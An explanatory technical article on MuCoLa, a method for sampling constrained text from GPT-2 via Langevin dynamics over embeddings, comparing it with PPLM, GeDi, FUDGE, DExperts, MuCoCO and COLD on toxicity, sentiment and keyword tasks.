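# MuCoLa: constrained sampling from language models with Langevin dynamics

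## What problem was MuCoLa built to solve, and how had others tried?

MuCoLa is a method for making a language model write text that meets stated requirements, such as avoiding insults or containing particular words, without retraining the model. The name is short for "multiple constraints" and "Langevin dynamics", a sampling technique from physics. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022) presented it in *Gradient-based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* that December at EMNLP, one of the main conferences on language processing. The preprint, released in May, was titled *Constrained Sampling from Language Models via Langevin Dynamics in Embedding Spaces*, and a US National Science Foundation record still lists the conference paper under that title.

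Most of the research described here used versions of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 continues whatever text it receives, which it learned to do from web pages, including offensive ones. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) drew 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, and an automatic scorer flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 52% of the prompts. Further training on cleaner text helps, but it takes a lot of compute for a large model, and every new requirement needs another round of training. It also tends to teach the model more than intended because, as Yang and Klein (2021) pointed out in *FUDGE*, the desired attribute is hard to separate from other peculiarities of the new training data. One could instead generate texts until one meets the requirement, which is correct in principle but impractical when such texts are rare.

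This left methods that keep the model's weights fixed and intervene while it generates text, which the survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) calls "decoding-time intervention". People did not just tell GPT-2 what to write, as they do with current chatbots, because it had not been trained to follow instructions. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (2024) later found that the best prompting methods on instruction-tuned models beat FUDGE, DExperts and other decoding methods at avoiding toxicity and controlling sentiment, and came close to human writers.

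### Writing from left to right

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The same factorisation gives a way to generate text, called left-to-right decoding. The program draws one token from the model's distribution, appends it, feeds the longer text back in and draws again. Some of the many variants draw only from the most likely tokens, and another, beam search, keeps several promising partial texts at once. The ordinary sampling variants never revise a token after writing it.

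A constraint here is a requirement on the output, written as a function of the text that must stay below some threshold. It can be soft, such as a classifier's probability that the text is toxic, or hard, such as whether a given word occurs. Constraints usually apply to the finished text, but a left-to-right decoder has to choose each token knowing only the text before it. The beginning can be misleading, since a review that opens with "I had expected to hate every minute of this film" might turn out to be a rave. Some constraints are hard even to evaluate early. A constraint that a translation should keep the meaning of its source has no obvious value when only its first four words have been written.

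Some constraints are easier to enforce because they can be checked as each word is added. Yang and Klein call these "prefix-checkable". For example, a program that writes verse can enforce metre by rejecting any word that immediately breaks it. Topic and formality cannot be checked this way, and neither can most of the properties people care about.

### Steering one token at a time

Bayes' rule shows what a left-to-right method would need to know. Write *a* for the desired attribute. Then

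P(next token | text so far, *a*) ∝ P(next token | text so far) × P(*a* | text so far plus that token)

The language model supplies the first factor. The second is the probability that the text, once finished, will have the attribute. If that probability were known exactly, choosing tokens one by one would produce texts that follow exactly the distribution of texts with the attribute. Left-to-right control is weak in practice because the probability has to be estimated, and the estimates are rough early in a sentence.

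FUDGE trains a classifier to estimate directly, from the start of a text, how likely the finished text is to have the desired attribute. For training data, Yang and Klein took texts with known labels, such as formal or informal, and gave every prefix of each text the label of the complete text. Suppose the language model has written a few words and gives the next token a probability of 0.6 of being "want" and 0.4 of being "prefer". The classifier estimates that the finished sentence has a 0.1 chance of being formal after "want" and a 0.8 chance after "prefer". FUDGE multiplies the two probabilities for each token, getting 0.06 and 0.32, and divides both products by their sum, 0.38. It then draws the next token using the resulting probabilities, about 0.16 for "want" and 0.84 for "prefer".

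This can produce something that looks like planning. When completing a couplet with a ten-syllable line that had to rhyme with "fear", FUDGE could have written "clear" after seven syllables, but it wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable. But Yang and Klein don't guarantee that the output will have the attribute. The classifier only approximates the true probability, and to save time FUDGE considers at most the 200 most likely tokens at each step.

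That cut-off limits computation, because an ordinary classifier has to run once for every candidate token, and vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoided this with a second, smaller language model, trained on labelled text to predict tokens under either label, such as "positive" or "negative". Running this model once per label gives probabilities for every candidate, and Bayes' rule converts them into a classification. If the text so far plus "delightful" is three times as probable under the positive label as under the negative one, and the two labels were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the text is positive is three in four. Comparing the labels also cancels out preferences they share, such as the high probability that a model trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" under either label. GeDi deliberately departs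 from Bayes' rule by raising the classification probability to a power greater than one and discarding some low-scoring candidates. This strengthens control, but the output no longer follows the exact conditional distribution.

DExperts does without a classification step. Liu and colleagues trained one small model on text with the desired attribute, the expert, and another on text with the undesired one, the anti-expert. At each step DExperts adds the expert's raw scores to the main model's and subtracts the anti-expert's, with a strength α. In terms of probabilities, each token's original probability gets multiplied by

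(P_expert / P_anti-expert)^α

and the results rescaled to sum to one. At α = 2, the value Liu and colleagues used against toxicity, a token that the expert rates twice as likely as the anti-expert does gains a factor of four. They chose this value by looking at the trade-off between toxicity and fluency. To protect fluency they also confine the choice to tokens that the main model already finds reasonably likely. DExperts needs nothing from the main model except its output scores, so Liu and colleagues could apply it to GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, which showed them only the top 100 tokens at each step.

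The earliest of these methods, PPLM, instead changes the model's internal activations. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues introduced it in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019). For every token already in the text, a model like GPT-2 stores intermediate results that all later predictions use. PPLM runs a small attribute model on these results, which can be as simple as a list of on-topic words or a single layer with about a thousand parameters. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the stored results would most increase the attribute's probability, and shifts them that way. It does this three to ten times before drawing the next token from the altered predictions. The model's weights never change.

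Without safeguards, PPLM soon produces nonsense that scores well with the attribute model, a problem that recurs in every later gradient method. PPLM therefore penalises predictions that stray far from the original model's, and mixes the original probabilities back in before drawing a token. It is also slow. Krause and colleagues measured about 3.1 seconds per token on the largest GPT-2, against less than 0.1 for GeDi. And it looks only one token ahead, whereas FUDGE's classifier predicts whether the finished text will have the desired attribute. FUDGE correctly completed 44% of 154 Shakespeare couplets and PPLM none, though Yang and Klein suspect that much of the gap came from PPLM's weak predictors of metre and rhyme, which have to rely on the model's last hidden layer.

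In the MuCoLa paper, Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov object that the whole family cannot revise a token once it is chosen, seldom handles more than one or a few kinds of constraint, and distorts the distribution it should sample from. These objections are not equally strong. FUDGE combined three predictors for its couplets, covering metre, rhyme and the end of a sentence, by adding their log-probabilities, which is legitimate if the attributes are roughly independent. The distortion objection fits GeDi and DExperts, with their tuned exponents, better than it fits FUDGE, which at least aims at the right distribution. The inability to revise is harder to answer. So is the objection, from the 2021 paper that came before MuCoLa, that these methods handle categories such as formal and informal but offer no good way to impose a graded requirement like closeness in meaning to another sentence.

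### Revising the whole sentence at once

*Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (Kumar, Malmi and colleagues, 2021) introduced MuCoCO, MuCoLa's direct ancestor. MuCoCO adjusts the whole sentence until it satisfies every constraint, rather than generating it from left to right. It aims to find the most probable output under the language model among those that keep each constraint function below its threshold.

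Gradient descent needs quantities that can change by small amounts, but tokens are discrete. MuCoCO therefore keeps a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary at each position in the sentence, initially uniform. At each step, it takes the most probable token at every position, runs the resulting sentence through the language model and the constraint models, and computes the gradient of the total loss with respect to each probability. It then multiplies each probability by exp(−step size × gradient) and rescales each position to sum to one. Tokens that raise the loss become less probable relative to those that lower it, and no probability can turn negative. MuCoCO runs this procedure, called exponentiated gradient descent, for 100 steps. Each constraint's weight in the loss is a Lagrange multiplier that rises for as long as the constraint is violated.

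In MuCoCO's early experiments, too, sentences quickly satisfied the constraints but did not read as English. MuCoCO therefore starts with thresholds so loose that only fluency matters, and tightens them between steps 40 and 80. For formality, the threshold on the negative log-probability falls from 10 to about 0.69, so the classifier's probability of "formal" need only exceed about 0.00005 at first but must reach 0.5 by the end. MuCoCO must also fix the sentence's length in advance, so it first generates an ordinary left-to-right output of length L, then tries every length from L − 5 to L + 5 and keeps the best result.

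Kumar, Malmi and colleagues compared MuCoCO with FUDGE on two tasks. The first was rewriting informal English as formal English, with 1,312 test sentences. The second was translating French film subtitles into formal English, with 1,360 sentence pairs chosen because their ordinary translations came out informal. They measured formality with separately trained classifiers and scored translations with BLEU, a standard measure of overlap in wording with a human translation.

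| Method and constraints | Rewriting: formal outputs | Rewriting: similarity of content | Translation: formal outputs | Translation: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 78% | 0.69 | 0% | 42.1 |
| FUDGE, formality | 85% | 0.71 | 6% | 39.2 |
| MuCoCO, formality | 93% | 0.67 | 30% | 37.5 |
| MuCoCO, formality and similarity | 92% | 0.71 | 23% | 39.8 |

With formality as the only constraint, MuCoCO made more sentences formal than FUDGE, 93% against 85% in rewriting and 30% against 6% in translation, but lost more of the content. The last row is better evidence for the method, because MuCoCO equals or beats FUDGE in every column once a second constraint requires similarity to the source. FUDGE cannot incorporate that second constraint. Some of the drop in BLEU is harmless, since a translation loses points for changing "gonna" to "going to".

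These results have two limitations. In the rewriting task, the grading classifier was trained on the same corpus as the one MuCoCO optimised against, which could inflate MuCoCO's score. The 30% formality rate also means that 70% of outputs failed a constraint written into the optimisation, at least according to a second classifier. Human judgements gave MuCoCO some support. Two annotators compared 100 of its translations, made with both constraints, with those of plain beam search, on faithfulness and formality together. Where the two agreed, they preferred MuCoCO's translation 37% of the time and beam search's 18%. There was no such comparison with FUDGE.

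MuCoCO was also slow. On a single consumer graphics card, it took about 90 minutes for some 1,200 sentences, compared with about 20 minutes for FUDGE and two to five for unconstrained beam search. At each position, MuCoCO optimises one number for every token in the vocabulary, and every step requires a forward and backward pass through all the models involved. Kumar, Malmi and colleagues suggested optimising embeddings instead, which are the much shorter vectors that a model uses to represent tokens. They expected this to save memory and remove the need for the models to share a vocabulary.

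They also wanted a method that could sample. MuCoCO is deterministic and returns one sentence per input. That suits translation but is a poor fit for open-ended writing, where one prompt has many good continuations and a user may want twenty-five different ones. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov report that starting the optimisation from different random points has little or no effect on the diversity of the results.

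*COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used sampling before MuCoLa did. It combined fluency and the constraints into an energy function, which gives a whole sequence a low score when the text is probable and meets the constraints. It then applied Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly takes a gradient step towards lower energy and adds random noise. With suitable noise and step sizes, and enough steps, this draws samples from a distribution that favours low-energy texts, whereas gradient descent without noise would settle at a single point. COLD keeps a vocabulary-sized vector at each position, as MuCoCO does, but fills it with raw scores instead of probabilities. Raw scores can take any value and don't have to sum to one, so they remain valid when noise is added.

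Their tasks show the benefit of seeing the whole sequence. In one, COLD receives the first and last sentences of a story and has to write the one in between, so half the relevant evidence comes after the text it is writing. A run took 2,000 steps. COLD then turns the scores back into words from left to right. At each position, it takes the language model's most likely tokens given the words already chosen, and picks the one it scored highest. Qin and colleagues added this stage because taking the top-scoring token at every position could give disfluent text, with the constraints in conflict.

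COLD's energy function is a weighted sum, with weights that Qin and colleagues chose on development data and kept fixed during a run. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov objected that such weights are hard to set when one constraint is a log-probability and another is a similarity between 0 and 1. They also objected that COLD's vocabulary-sized vectors use up a graphics card's memory on all but short texts. MuCoLa keeps COLD's noise, returns to MuCoCO's thresholds, and runs the whole search in embedding space.

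## How does MuCoLa produce a sentence?

MuCoLa starts with a row of random tokens and revises all of them together, up to 250 times, until the text is both probable and acceptable. Given a prompt x, the goal is to draw a continuation y from the language model's distribution P(y | x), subject to

fᵢ(y) ≤ εᵢ for every constraint i

Each function fᵢ decreases as the text better meets constraint i, and εᵢ is the highest value allowed. To avoid toxic text, Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov set fᵢ to the logarithm of a classifier's toxicity probability and εᵢ to log 0.01, so a continuation passes if the classifier gives it at most a 1% chance of being toxic.

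### The energy function

MuCoLa turns this goal into a single number to minimise:

E(y) = −log P(y | x) − Σ λᵢ (εᵢ − fᵢ(y))

The first term is low when the text is probable. Each λᵢ in the second term is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that cannot fall below zero. When the text violates constraint i, the difference εᵢ − fᵢ(y) is negative, and the energy rises by λᵢ times the size of the violation.

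Fixed weights like COLD's are hard to set, and in the MuCoCO paper, Kumar, Malmi and colleagues raised the more basic objection that some good compromises can't be reached with any fixed weights. Suppose a model could write only three sentences, scored for improbability and toxicity, with lower scores better. Sentence A scores 0 and 10, B scores 6 and 6, and C scores 10 and 0. With equal weights, A and C average 5 and B averages 6. Any other weights lower the average of either A or C and leave B's at 6, so no weights select B. A threshold of 6 on toxicity does select B, because it is the more probable of the two sentences that pass. In the MuCoCO paper's translation example, which had two losses, fixed weights always reduced one loss and failed to reduce the other.

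MuCoLa therefore lets the weights move. Every multiplier starts at zero and changes according to

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + α (fᵢ(y) − εᵢ))

with the rate α set to 1. Suppose the current text has a toxicity probability of 0.2. Its logarithm is about −1.6 and the threshold is about −4.6, so one update raises λ from 0 to about 3.0. At that weight, halving the toxicity lowers the energy as much as making the text eight times more probable, and the search turns towards cleaner wording.

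Now suppose the toxicity falls to 0.005, half the permitted level. Each update then lowers the multiplier by only log 2, about 0.69, so it takes five updates to return to zero. MuCoLa normally updates its multipliers once every 20 iterations, so this would take 100 iterations. Until then, the energy would keep pushing toxicity lower, making the text less fluent. Once λ reached zero, toxicity could rise above the threshold again, and the cycle would repeat.

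MuCoCO reduces these oscillations by damping, and MuCoLa does the same. In the energy, damping replaces λᵢ by

λᵢ − d (εᵢ − fᵢ(y))

and treats the correction as a constant when computing gradients. MuCoCO used d = 1. If λ is 3.0 and the toxicity is still 0.2, the damped weight is about 6.0. As soon as the toxicity reaches 0.005, the weight drops to about 2.3, before the multiplier itself has changed at all.

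When the text meets every constraint and the multipliers have returned to zero, only −log P(y | x) remains in the energy function. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov therefore describe the output as a sample from the language model. With fixed weights, the constraints would keep distorting the distribution even after the text satisfied them.

### Computing gradients on embeddings

To compute the gradient of the energy, MuCoLa represents the token at each position by its embedding from the language model's embedding table. For GPT-2 Large, the model used in most of the experiments, each embedding has 1,280 numbers, while a vector with one entry per vocabulary item would have 50,257.

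GPT-2 takes the embeddings as input and computes a vector h at each position. The probability that the next token is the one with embedding e is proportional to exp(h · e), apart from an optional bias term. Each embedding therefore affects the energy in two ways, as the token to predict and as context for every later prediction. The gradient includes both effects, so if a word near the end fits badly with one near the beginning, either can change.

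This formula multiplies h by the model's input embeddings, which works because GPT-2 shares one table between input and output. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov state that, for a model with two tables, one can optimise vectors from the output table with no significant loss. In *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) adapted MuCoLa to write program code and treated a shared table as a requirement. They ran it on only one of their seven open models, StarCoder2-3B.

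The constraint classifiers must use the same vectors as the language model. An ordinary toxicity classifier has its own vocabulary and embeddings, so it can't use GPT-2's vectors. For their classifier, Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov took RoBERTa, a pretrained model often used for classification, and replaced its embedding table with GPT-2 Large's. They kept that table frozen and added a trainable layer to shrink each vector to the size RoBERTa takes. They trained the classifier on about 160,000 toxic and 160,000 non-toxic comments, and it reached about 93% accuracy on held-out examples. MuCoLa avoids retraining the language model, but a user can't add an existing classifier as is. The MuCoCO paper predicted that using embeddings would remove the need for a shared vocabulary, but MuCoLa's models still need one.

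Constraints can also come from language models. One sentiment constraint requires the text to be more probable next to "This is amazing" than next to "This is terrible". GPT-2 can already compute both probabilities, so this constraint needs no training.

### One update

At each iteration, MuCoLa changes the embedding ẽ at every position:

ẽ ← Proj(ẽ − η ∇E + √(2ηβ) z)

The gradient step, −η∇E, moves the embedding towards lower energy, with step size η. The next term adds noise, where z is a vector of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and β sets the strength of the noise. The noise lets the search leave a mediocre solution. COLD uses the same Langevin dynamics, which researchers had used on images and audio before Qin and colleagues applied it to text.

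The projection, Proj, replaces the resulting vector with the nearest entry in the embedding table by straight-line distance, so each position holds a real token after every iteration. In preliminary experiments without projection, Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov found that most low-energy solutions were garbled text. Language models and classifiers are trained on the embeddings of real tokens, so their scores aren't necessarily reliable for vectors in between. A gradient search can easily find such vectors that score well on both fluency and toxicity but don't correspond to any sensible sentence.

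Projection can undo small steps. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, with embeddings at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The current token is at (1, 1), the gradient there is (2, 0.4), and there is no noise. A step size of 0.1 moves the vector to (0.8, 0.96), and projection returns it to (1, 1). The next step starts from the same point with the same gradient, so the token never changes, whereas in ordinary gradient descent the small steps would add up. A step size of 0.6 moves the vector to (−0.2, 0.76), which projects to (−1, 1), so the token's embedding changes only in the first coordinate, where the gradient is stronger.

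The right step size depends on how far apart a model's embeddings lie. Fu and colleagues report that on StarCoder2, the original minimum step size of 0.1 made it hard for the search to settle, so they lowered it to 0.03. They also raised the multiplier rate α from 1 to 10, because violations were only about 0.5 on StarCoder2, compared with about 5 on GPT-2, and the multipliers would otherwise have grown too slowly. MuCoLa has no constraint weights to set, but it will probably still need retuning for each new model.

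### Noise, stopping and failure

Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov reduced the noise as sampling went on. They started β at 5.0 and lowered it by about 4.5% per iteration until it reached 0.05 after 100 iterations, then kept it there for the remaining 150. At a step size of 0.1, the random push to each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1.0 at the start and 0.1 at the end. The early iterations explore widely, and the later ones leave time to turn the result into a fluent sentence. Starting from zeros or from an ordinary GPT-2 output made no significant difference to the final text.

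A text that has stopped changing may be a good solution, or it may be stuck because the steps are too small, as in the example. To tell which, MuCoLa raises the step size linearly over 40 iterations. If the text still does not change and meets all the constraints, MuCoLa stops and returns it. If the text stops changing while it violates a constraint, MuCoLa updates that constraint's multiplier at every iteration, instead of every twentieth, until the text changes again.

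When a run reaches the limit of 250 iterations without settling, MuCoLa returns the most probable text among those that appeared at least five times during the run. If no text appeared that often, the run fails and MuCoLa starts again from new random tokens. If the restarts also fail, it generates the continuation from left to right by nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.96. This fallback produces ordinary GPT-2 text instead of a half-finished sequence, but it ignores the constraints, so the continuation can still be toxic.

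### Requiring a particular word

A hard constraint, such as the presence of the word "guitar", has no classifier to supply a gradient. MuCoLa uses distances between embeddings instead. For a required word w, it first converts the distances at each position n into probabilities:

πₙ(w) = exp(−‖ẽₙ − e_w‖²) / Σᵥ exp(−‖ẽₙ − eᵥ‖²)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The closer the embedding at position n is to the embedding of w, relative to those of other tokens, the higher πₙ(w) is. The penalty for position n is gₙ = −log πₙ(w).

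The user has not said where the word should go, so MuCoLa has to choose a position. It uses the Gumbel-softmax, a way of making a random choice that still lets gradients through. It scores each position at −gₙ/τ, adds random noise to each score and takes the highest. Positions already close to the required word are most likely to be chosen, but the noise makes other choices possible. The constraint function is the penalty gₙ at the chosen position. (The formula in the paper's appendix has the opposite sign, which would favour positions furthest from the required word and contradicts the explanation beside it.) A lower temperature τ makes the choice less random. Fu and colleagues found that the original value of 0.5 made the choice too uncertain on StarCoder2, so they used 0.01.

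When w is at the chosen position, the penalty is −log π_w(w), where π_w(w) is the probability of w at its own embedding. This penalty is above zero because other tokens get some of the probability, and it differs from word to word. MuCoLa therefore gives each keyword its own threshold, −log π_w(w) + 0.1. In the four-token vocabulary above, the penalty is about 0.04 if the required token is present and at least 4.04 if another token is in its place, so a threshold of about 0.14 separates the two cases.

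For a real vocabulary, the guarantee holds only if w's own embedding gives w a higher probability than any other token's embedding does. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov observed that this was true of every table they used, and conjectured that it is true of any table whose entries are not too close together. A distance of 1 can be too close. Suppose a required word has one neighbour at that distance on one side and ten tokens bunched together at the same distance on the other. The required word gets a probability of about 0.20 at its own embedding, where the ten tokens take much of the probability, but about 0.24 at the lone neighbour's. The neighbour would then satisfy the constraint even though the required word was missing. The margin of 0.1 makes the condition slightly stricter, because another token also passes if its penalty is within 0.1 of the required word's. A user can check a given table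 in advance, or search the finished text for the word.

The preprint's main text has a simpler version. Its penalty is the squared distance ‖ẽₙ − e_w‖², which is zero when the word is present, so one threshold of 0.1 serves every word. Taking the logarithm of πₙ(w) shows how the two are related:

gₙ = ‖ẽₙ − e_w‖² + log Σᵥ exp(−‖ẽₙ − eᵥ‖²)

The published penalty adds to the plain distance a term that grows as more tokens lie near the embedding. This term pushes the embedding away from competing tokens, but it also makes the threshold depend on the word and the guarantee depend on the embedding table. With the plain distance alone, the guarantee holds for a small enough threshold as long as no two tokens lie very close together.

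MuCoLa computes the penalty for a phrase by averaging the penalties of its tokens over consecutive positions. Fu and colleagues found that MuCoLa struggled with phrases of many tokens, which are common in code, and had trouble distinguishing "[" from "(".

### Memory, speed and length

For a text of L tokens, MuCoLa adjusts L × d numbers, where d is the embedding length, while MuCoCO and COLD adjust L × |V|, where |V| is the vocabulary size. With GPT-2 Large and 20 tokens, that is about 26,000 numbers instead of about a million. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov tested how long a text could be with each representation before a graphics card ran out of memory. On a 24-gigabyte card with one classifier, the limit was 500 tokens with embeddings and 20 with vocabulary-sized vectors. With two additional language models as constraints, the limits were 200 and 10. These figures are rough because they tried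 only seven lengths between 10 and 1,000.

The practical gain was large, but storing fewer numbers doesn't fully explain it. Vocabulary-sized vectors for 50 tokens take up only about 10 megabytes at standard precision, yet that length failed on the 24-gigabyte card. Other parts of the computation must have used most of the memory, and a more memory-efficient implementation might have narrowed the gap.

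MuCoLa is slow despite using embeddings because, like MuCoCO, it has to run every model forward and backward at each iteration, and there can be 250 iterations before any restart. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov put it at 15 to 20 times slower than left-to-right decoding. *BOLT* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) timed several methods on a sentiment task, running 20 texts at once on a single GPU. MuCoLa produced 0.80 tokens per second, COLD 2.04, and BOLT 13.79. COLD's higher speed is some evidence against the MuCoLa paper's argument that searching over vocabulary-sized scores takes much longer to converge, although the comparison also depends on how many iterations each program ran. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) later reported more than twice BOLT's speed.

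Like MuCoCO, MuCoLa needs the length to be fixed in advance. It can replace any token but cannot insert one, so making room for an extra word means changing every token after it. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov therefore tried several lengths. For translation, they ran MuCoLa at every length from an ordinary translation's to ten tokens more, and kept the version with the highest average log-probability per token. For texts with required keywords, they ran it at 10, 20 and 40 tokens, with three restarts each, then let the language model continue the text from left to right.

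## How did MuCoLa score against PPLM, GeDi, FUDGE, DExperts and COLD?

MuCoLa did best at avoiding toxicity and at including required words. On sentiment, it roughly tied with DExperts for short positive texts but did worse for negative texts and longer ones. These results date from 2022 and come almost entirely from versions of GPT-2. Kumar and colleagues compared MuCoLa with PPLM only on toxicity and with COLD only on a keyword task, copying both rivals' scores from earlier papers. Neither the May preprint nor the December conference paper tests MuCoLa and MuCoCO on the same task, so it is unclear whether MuCoLa produces better text than MuCoCO or just needs less memory.

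### Avoiding toxicity

For the toxicity test, Kumar and colleagues reused the 10,000 harmless prompts from the DExperts paper, again with 25 continuations per prompt, each 20 tokens long. Perspective API, an online service for moderating comments, scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. It defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. A continuation counted as toxic if it scored above 0.5.

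Kumar and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model, in this case the larger GPT-2 XL. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, which is not always better. Because MuCoLa is supposed to sample from GPT-2, they treated the perplexity of ordinary GPT-2 text as the target.

| Method | Probability of at least one toxic continuation | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
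|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.520 | 0.527 | 25.45 |
| PPLM (preprint only) | 0.518 | 0.520 | 32.58 |
| FUDGE | 0.371 | 0.437 | 12.97 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.363 | 60.03 |
| DExperts | 0.118 | 0.302 | 38.20 |
| MuCoLa | 0.088 | 0.308 | 29.92 |

MuCoLa produced at least one toxic continuation for about 880 of the 10,000 prompts, compared with about 1,180 for DExperts. That difference is too large to be due to chance. DExperts had a slightly lower average maximum toxicity, which is the worst of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over prompts. The two measures can disagree because the first counts a continuation as toxic only if it scores at least 0.5. For example, a method whose worst scores on two prompts are 0.45 and 0.45 has a higher average than one whose worst scores are 0.10 and 0.75, even though it produced no toxic text.

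The table gives GPT-2's perplexity as 25.45, but its caption gives 38.6. The table's figure is the right one, because it comes from the same prompts as the other models' scores. It supports the claim that MuCoLa comes closest to GPT-2, since MuCoLa is off by about 4.5 and DExperts by about 12.8. By the caption's figure, DExperts would be closer, off by only 0.4 compared with 8.7 for MuCoLa. The caption probably repeats GPT-2's score from the sentiment test by mistake, since that score was also 38.6.

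The table also understates how fluent DExperts can be, because its figures come from the smallest of the three sizes of expert that Liu and colleagues trained. The MuCoLa preprint, however, describes the experts as fine-tuned from GPT-2 Large. With the largest experts, DExperts had a perplexity of 32.41 and a toxicity probability of 0.128. MuCoLa still does better on both, but its lead in perplexity shrinks from 8.3 points to 2.5.

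FUDGE may also have been at a disadvantage. Kumar and colleagues let it choose from only the 10 most likely tokens at each step, which they describe as a recommended setting. This limit makes the text predictable, which explains the perplexity of 12.97, but it also leaves the classifier few alternatives to an unsuitable word.

A more serious problem is that the scores come from different dates. Kumar and colleagues took the rows for GPT-2, PPLM, GeDi and DExperts from the 2021 DExperts paper, where PPLM had run on only 1,000 of the prompts because it was slow. They scored FUDGE and MuCoLa themselves. This matters because Perspective API's operators retrain it, often without telling users. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the dataset from which the 10,000 prompts come. About 21,700 prompts had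 originally scored above the toxicity threshold, but by February 2023 only about 11,700 did.

Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of UDDIA, another method whose developers had compared it with the 2021 figures. UDDIA's average maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but the older methods' scores fell too, and UDDIA compared less favorably with them than it had originally. If Perspective API had already become more lenient by 2022, the original comparison would also make MuCoLa look better than it should against the older methods. The size of any such effect is unknown because Pozzobon and colleagues did not rescore MuCoLa's outputs. MuCoLa's lead over DExperts, three percentage points, is small enough that it might disappear if both methods were scored with the same version of the API. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service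 closes after December 31, 2026, so nobody will be able to rescore the texts with it after that.

Human raters found only small differences between MuCoLa and DExperts, which is unsurprising because both rarely produced toxic continuations. If every continuation carried the same risk, the probabilities in the table would correspond to about 0.5% of single continuations being toxic for DExperts and 0.4% for MuCoLa, against 2.9% for GPT-2. The true averages are somewhat higher because some prompts are riskier than others, but a rater comparing two random continuations will still usually see two harmless ones. Even when Liu and colleagues had raters compare DExperts with plain GPT-2, the raters judged DExperts less toxic only 10 percentage points more often than they judged it more toxic.

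Lowering MuCoLa's toxicity threshold reduced toxic output. On 100 prompts, Kumar and colleagues lowered the permitted toxicity probability from 0.5 to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.01, and the probability of at least one toxic continuation fell from 0.268 to 0.200, 0.158 and 0.094. Perplexity stayed between about 29 and 33, so stricter control did not make the text noticeably less fluent, and diversity fell only slightly. The preprint's version of this test has no unconstrained run, so it can't separate the effect of the constraint from that of MuCoLa's sampling method.

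### Controlling sentiment

For sentiment, each method continued 15 short prompts, such as "Once upon a time", 20 times each. This gave 300 texts per setting, far fewer than in the toxicity test. Kumar and colleagues scored the texts with three classifiers that none of the methods had used, one trained on film reviews, one on Yelp reviews and one on 15 datasets. They considered the third the most reliable, because methods trained on film reviews tended to do worse on the Yelp classifier and vice versa.

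The table gives the preprint's results for positive sentiment under the third classifier. All methods learned sentiment from film reviews, and the last row adds a second constraint learned from Yelp. Diversity is the number of distinct three-token sequences relative to the length of the text.

| Method | 20 tokens: positive | Perplexity | Diversity | 50 tokens: positive | Perplexity | Diversity |
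|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 61.3% | 38.6 | 0.88 | 61.3% | 36.3 | 0.94 |
| FUDGE | 79.3% | 10.3 | 0.84 | 84.7% | 8.5 | 0.92 |
| GeDi | 99.7% | 268.7 | 0.84 | 96.7% | 148.4 | 0.93 |
| DExperts | 95.4% | 55.4 | 0.87 | 99.5% | 39.5 | 0.94 |
| MuCoLa, one classifier | 88.0% | 27.9 | 0.82 | 91.3% | 15.3 | 0.76 |
| MuCoLa, DExperts' models | 93.7% | 32.2 | 0.80 | 84.7% | 28.2 | 0.83 |
| MuCoLa, two classifiers | 96.0% | 28.9 | 0.74 | 94.7% | 29.4 | 0.79 |

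At 20 tokens, MuCoLa with two classifiers was level with DExperts, as the difference of 0.6 percentage points is about two texts out of 300. GeDi's texts were the most positive, but their perplexity was seven times GPT-2's. MuCoLa had a larger lead over DExperts on the Yelp classifier, 91.0% to 83.4%, but this version of MuCoLa was trained on Yelp reviews, unlike this version of DExperts.

The fairest comparison is between DExperts and the version of MuCoLa that used DExperts' own models. The constraint required each text to be more probable under the positive expert than under the negative one, so both methods had the same information about sentiment. MuCoLa's texts were slightly less positive than DExperts', 93.7% against 95.4%, and less diverse. Their perplexity was much closer to GPT-2's, at 6 points below it, while that of DExperts' texts was 17 points above. This supports, at least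 for short texts, Kumar and colleagues' argument that MuCoLa changes the original text less than a method that alters every next-token distribution.

With two classifiers, MuCoLa scored 0.74 on diversity, compared with 0.88 for GPT-2. Kumar and colleagues considered this loss of diversity acceptable in exchange for meeting the constraint. The loss is more serious than it sounds, because they had wanted a sampler partly to get many different texts from one prompt.

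At 50 tokens, DExperts was clearly better, reaching 99.5% with a perplexity close to GPT-2's and no loss of diversity. Many of MuCoLa's texts ended in repetition. One continuation of "Once upon a time" included "the people were the most kind, the people were the most just". Kumar and colleagues attributed this to language models giving repeated phrases unusually high probabilities, so a method that looks for probable text will favor them. MuCoLa's perplexity of 15.3 with one classifier is therefore a bad sign, because ordinary GPT-2 text of that length had a perplexity of 36.3 and repeated itself far less.

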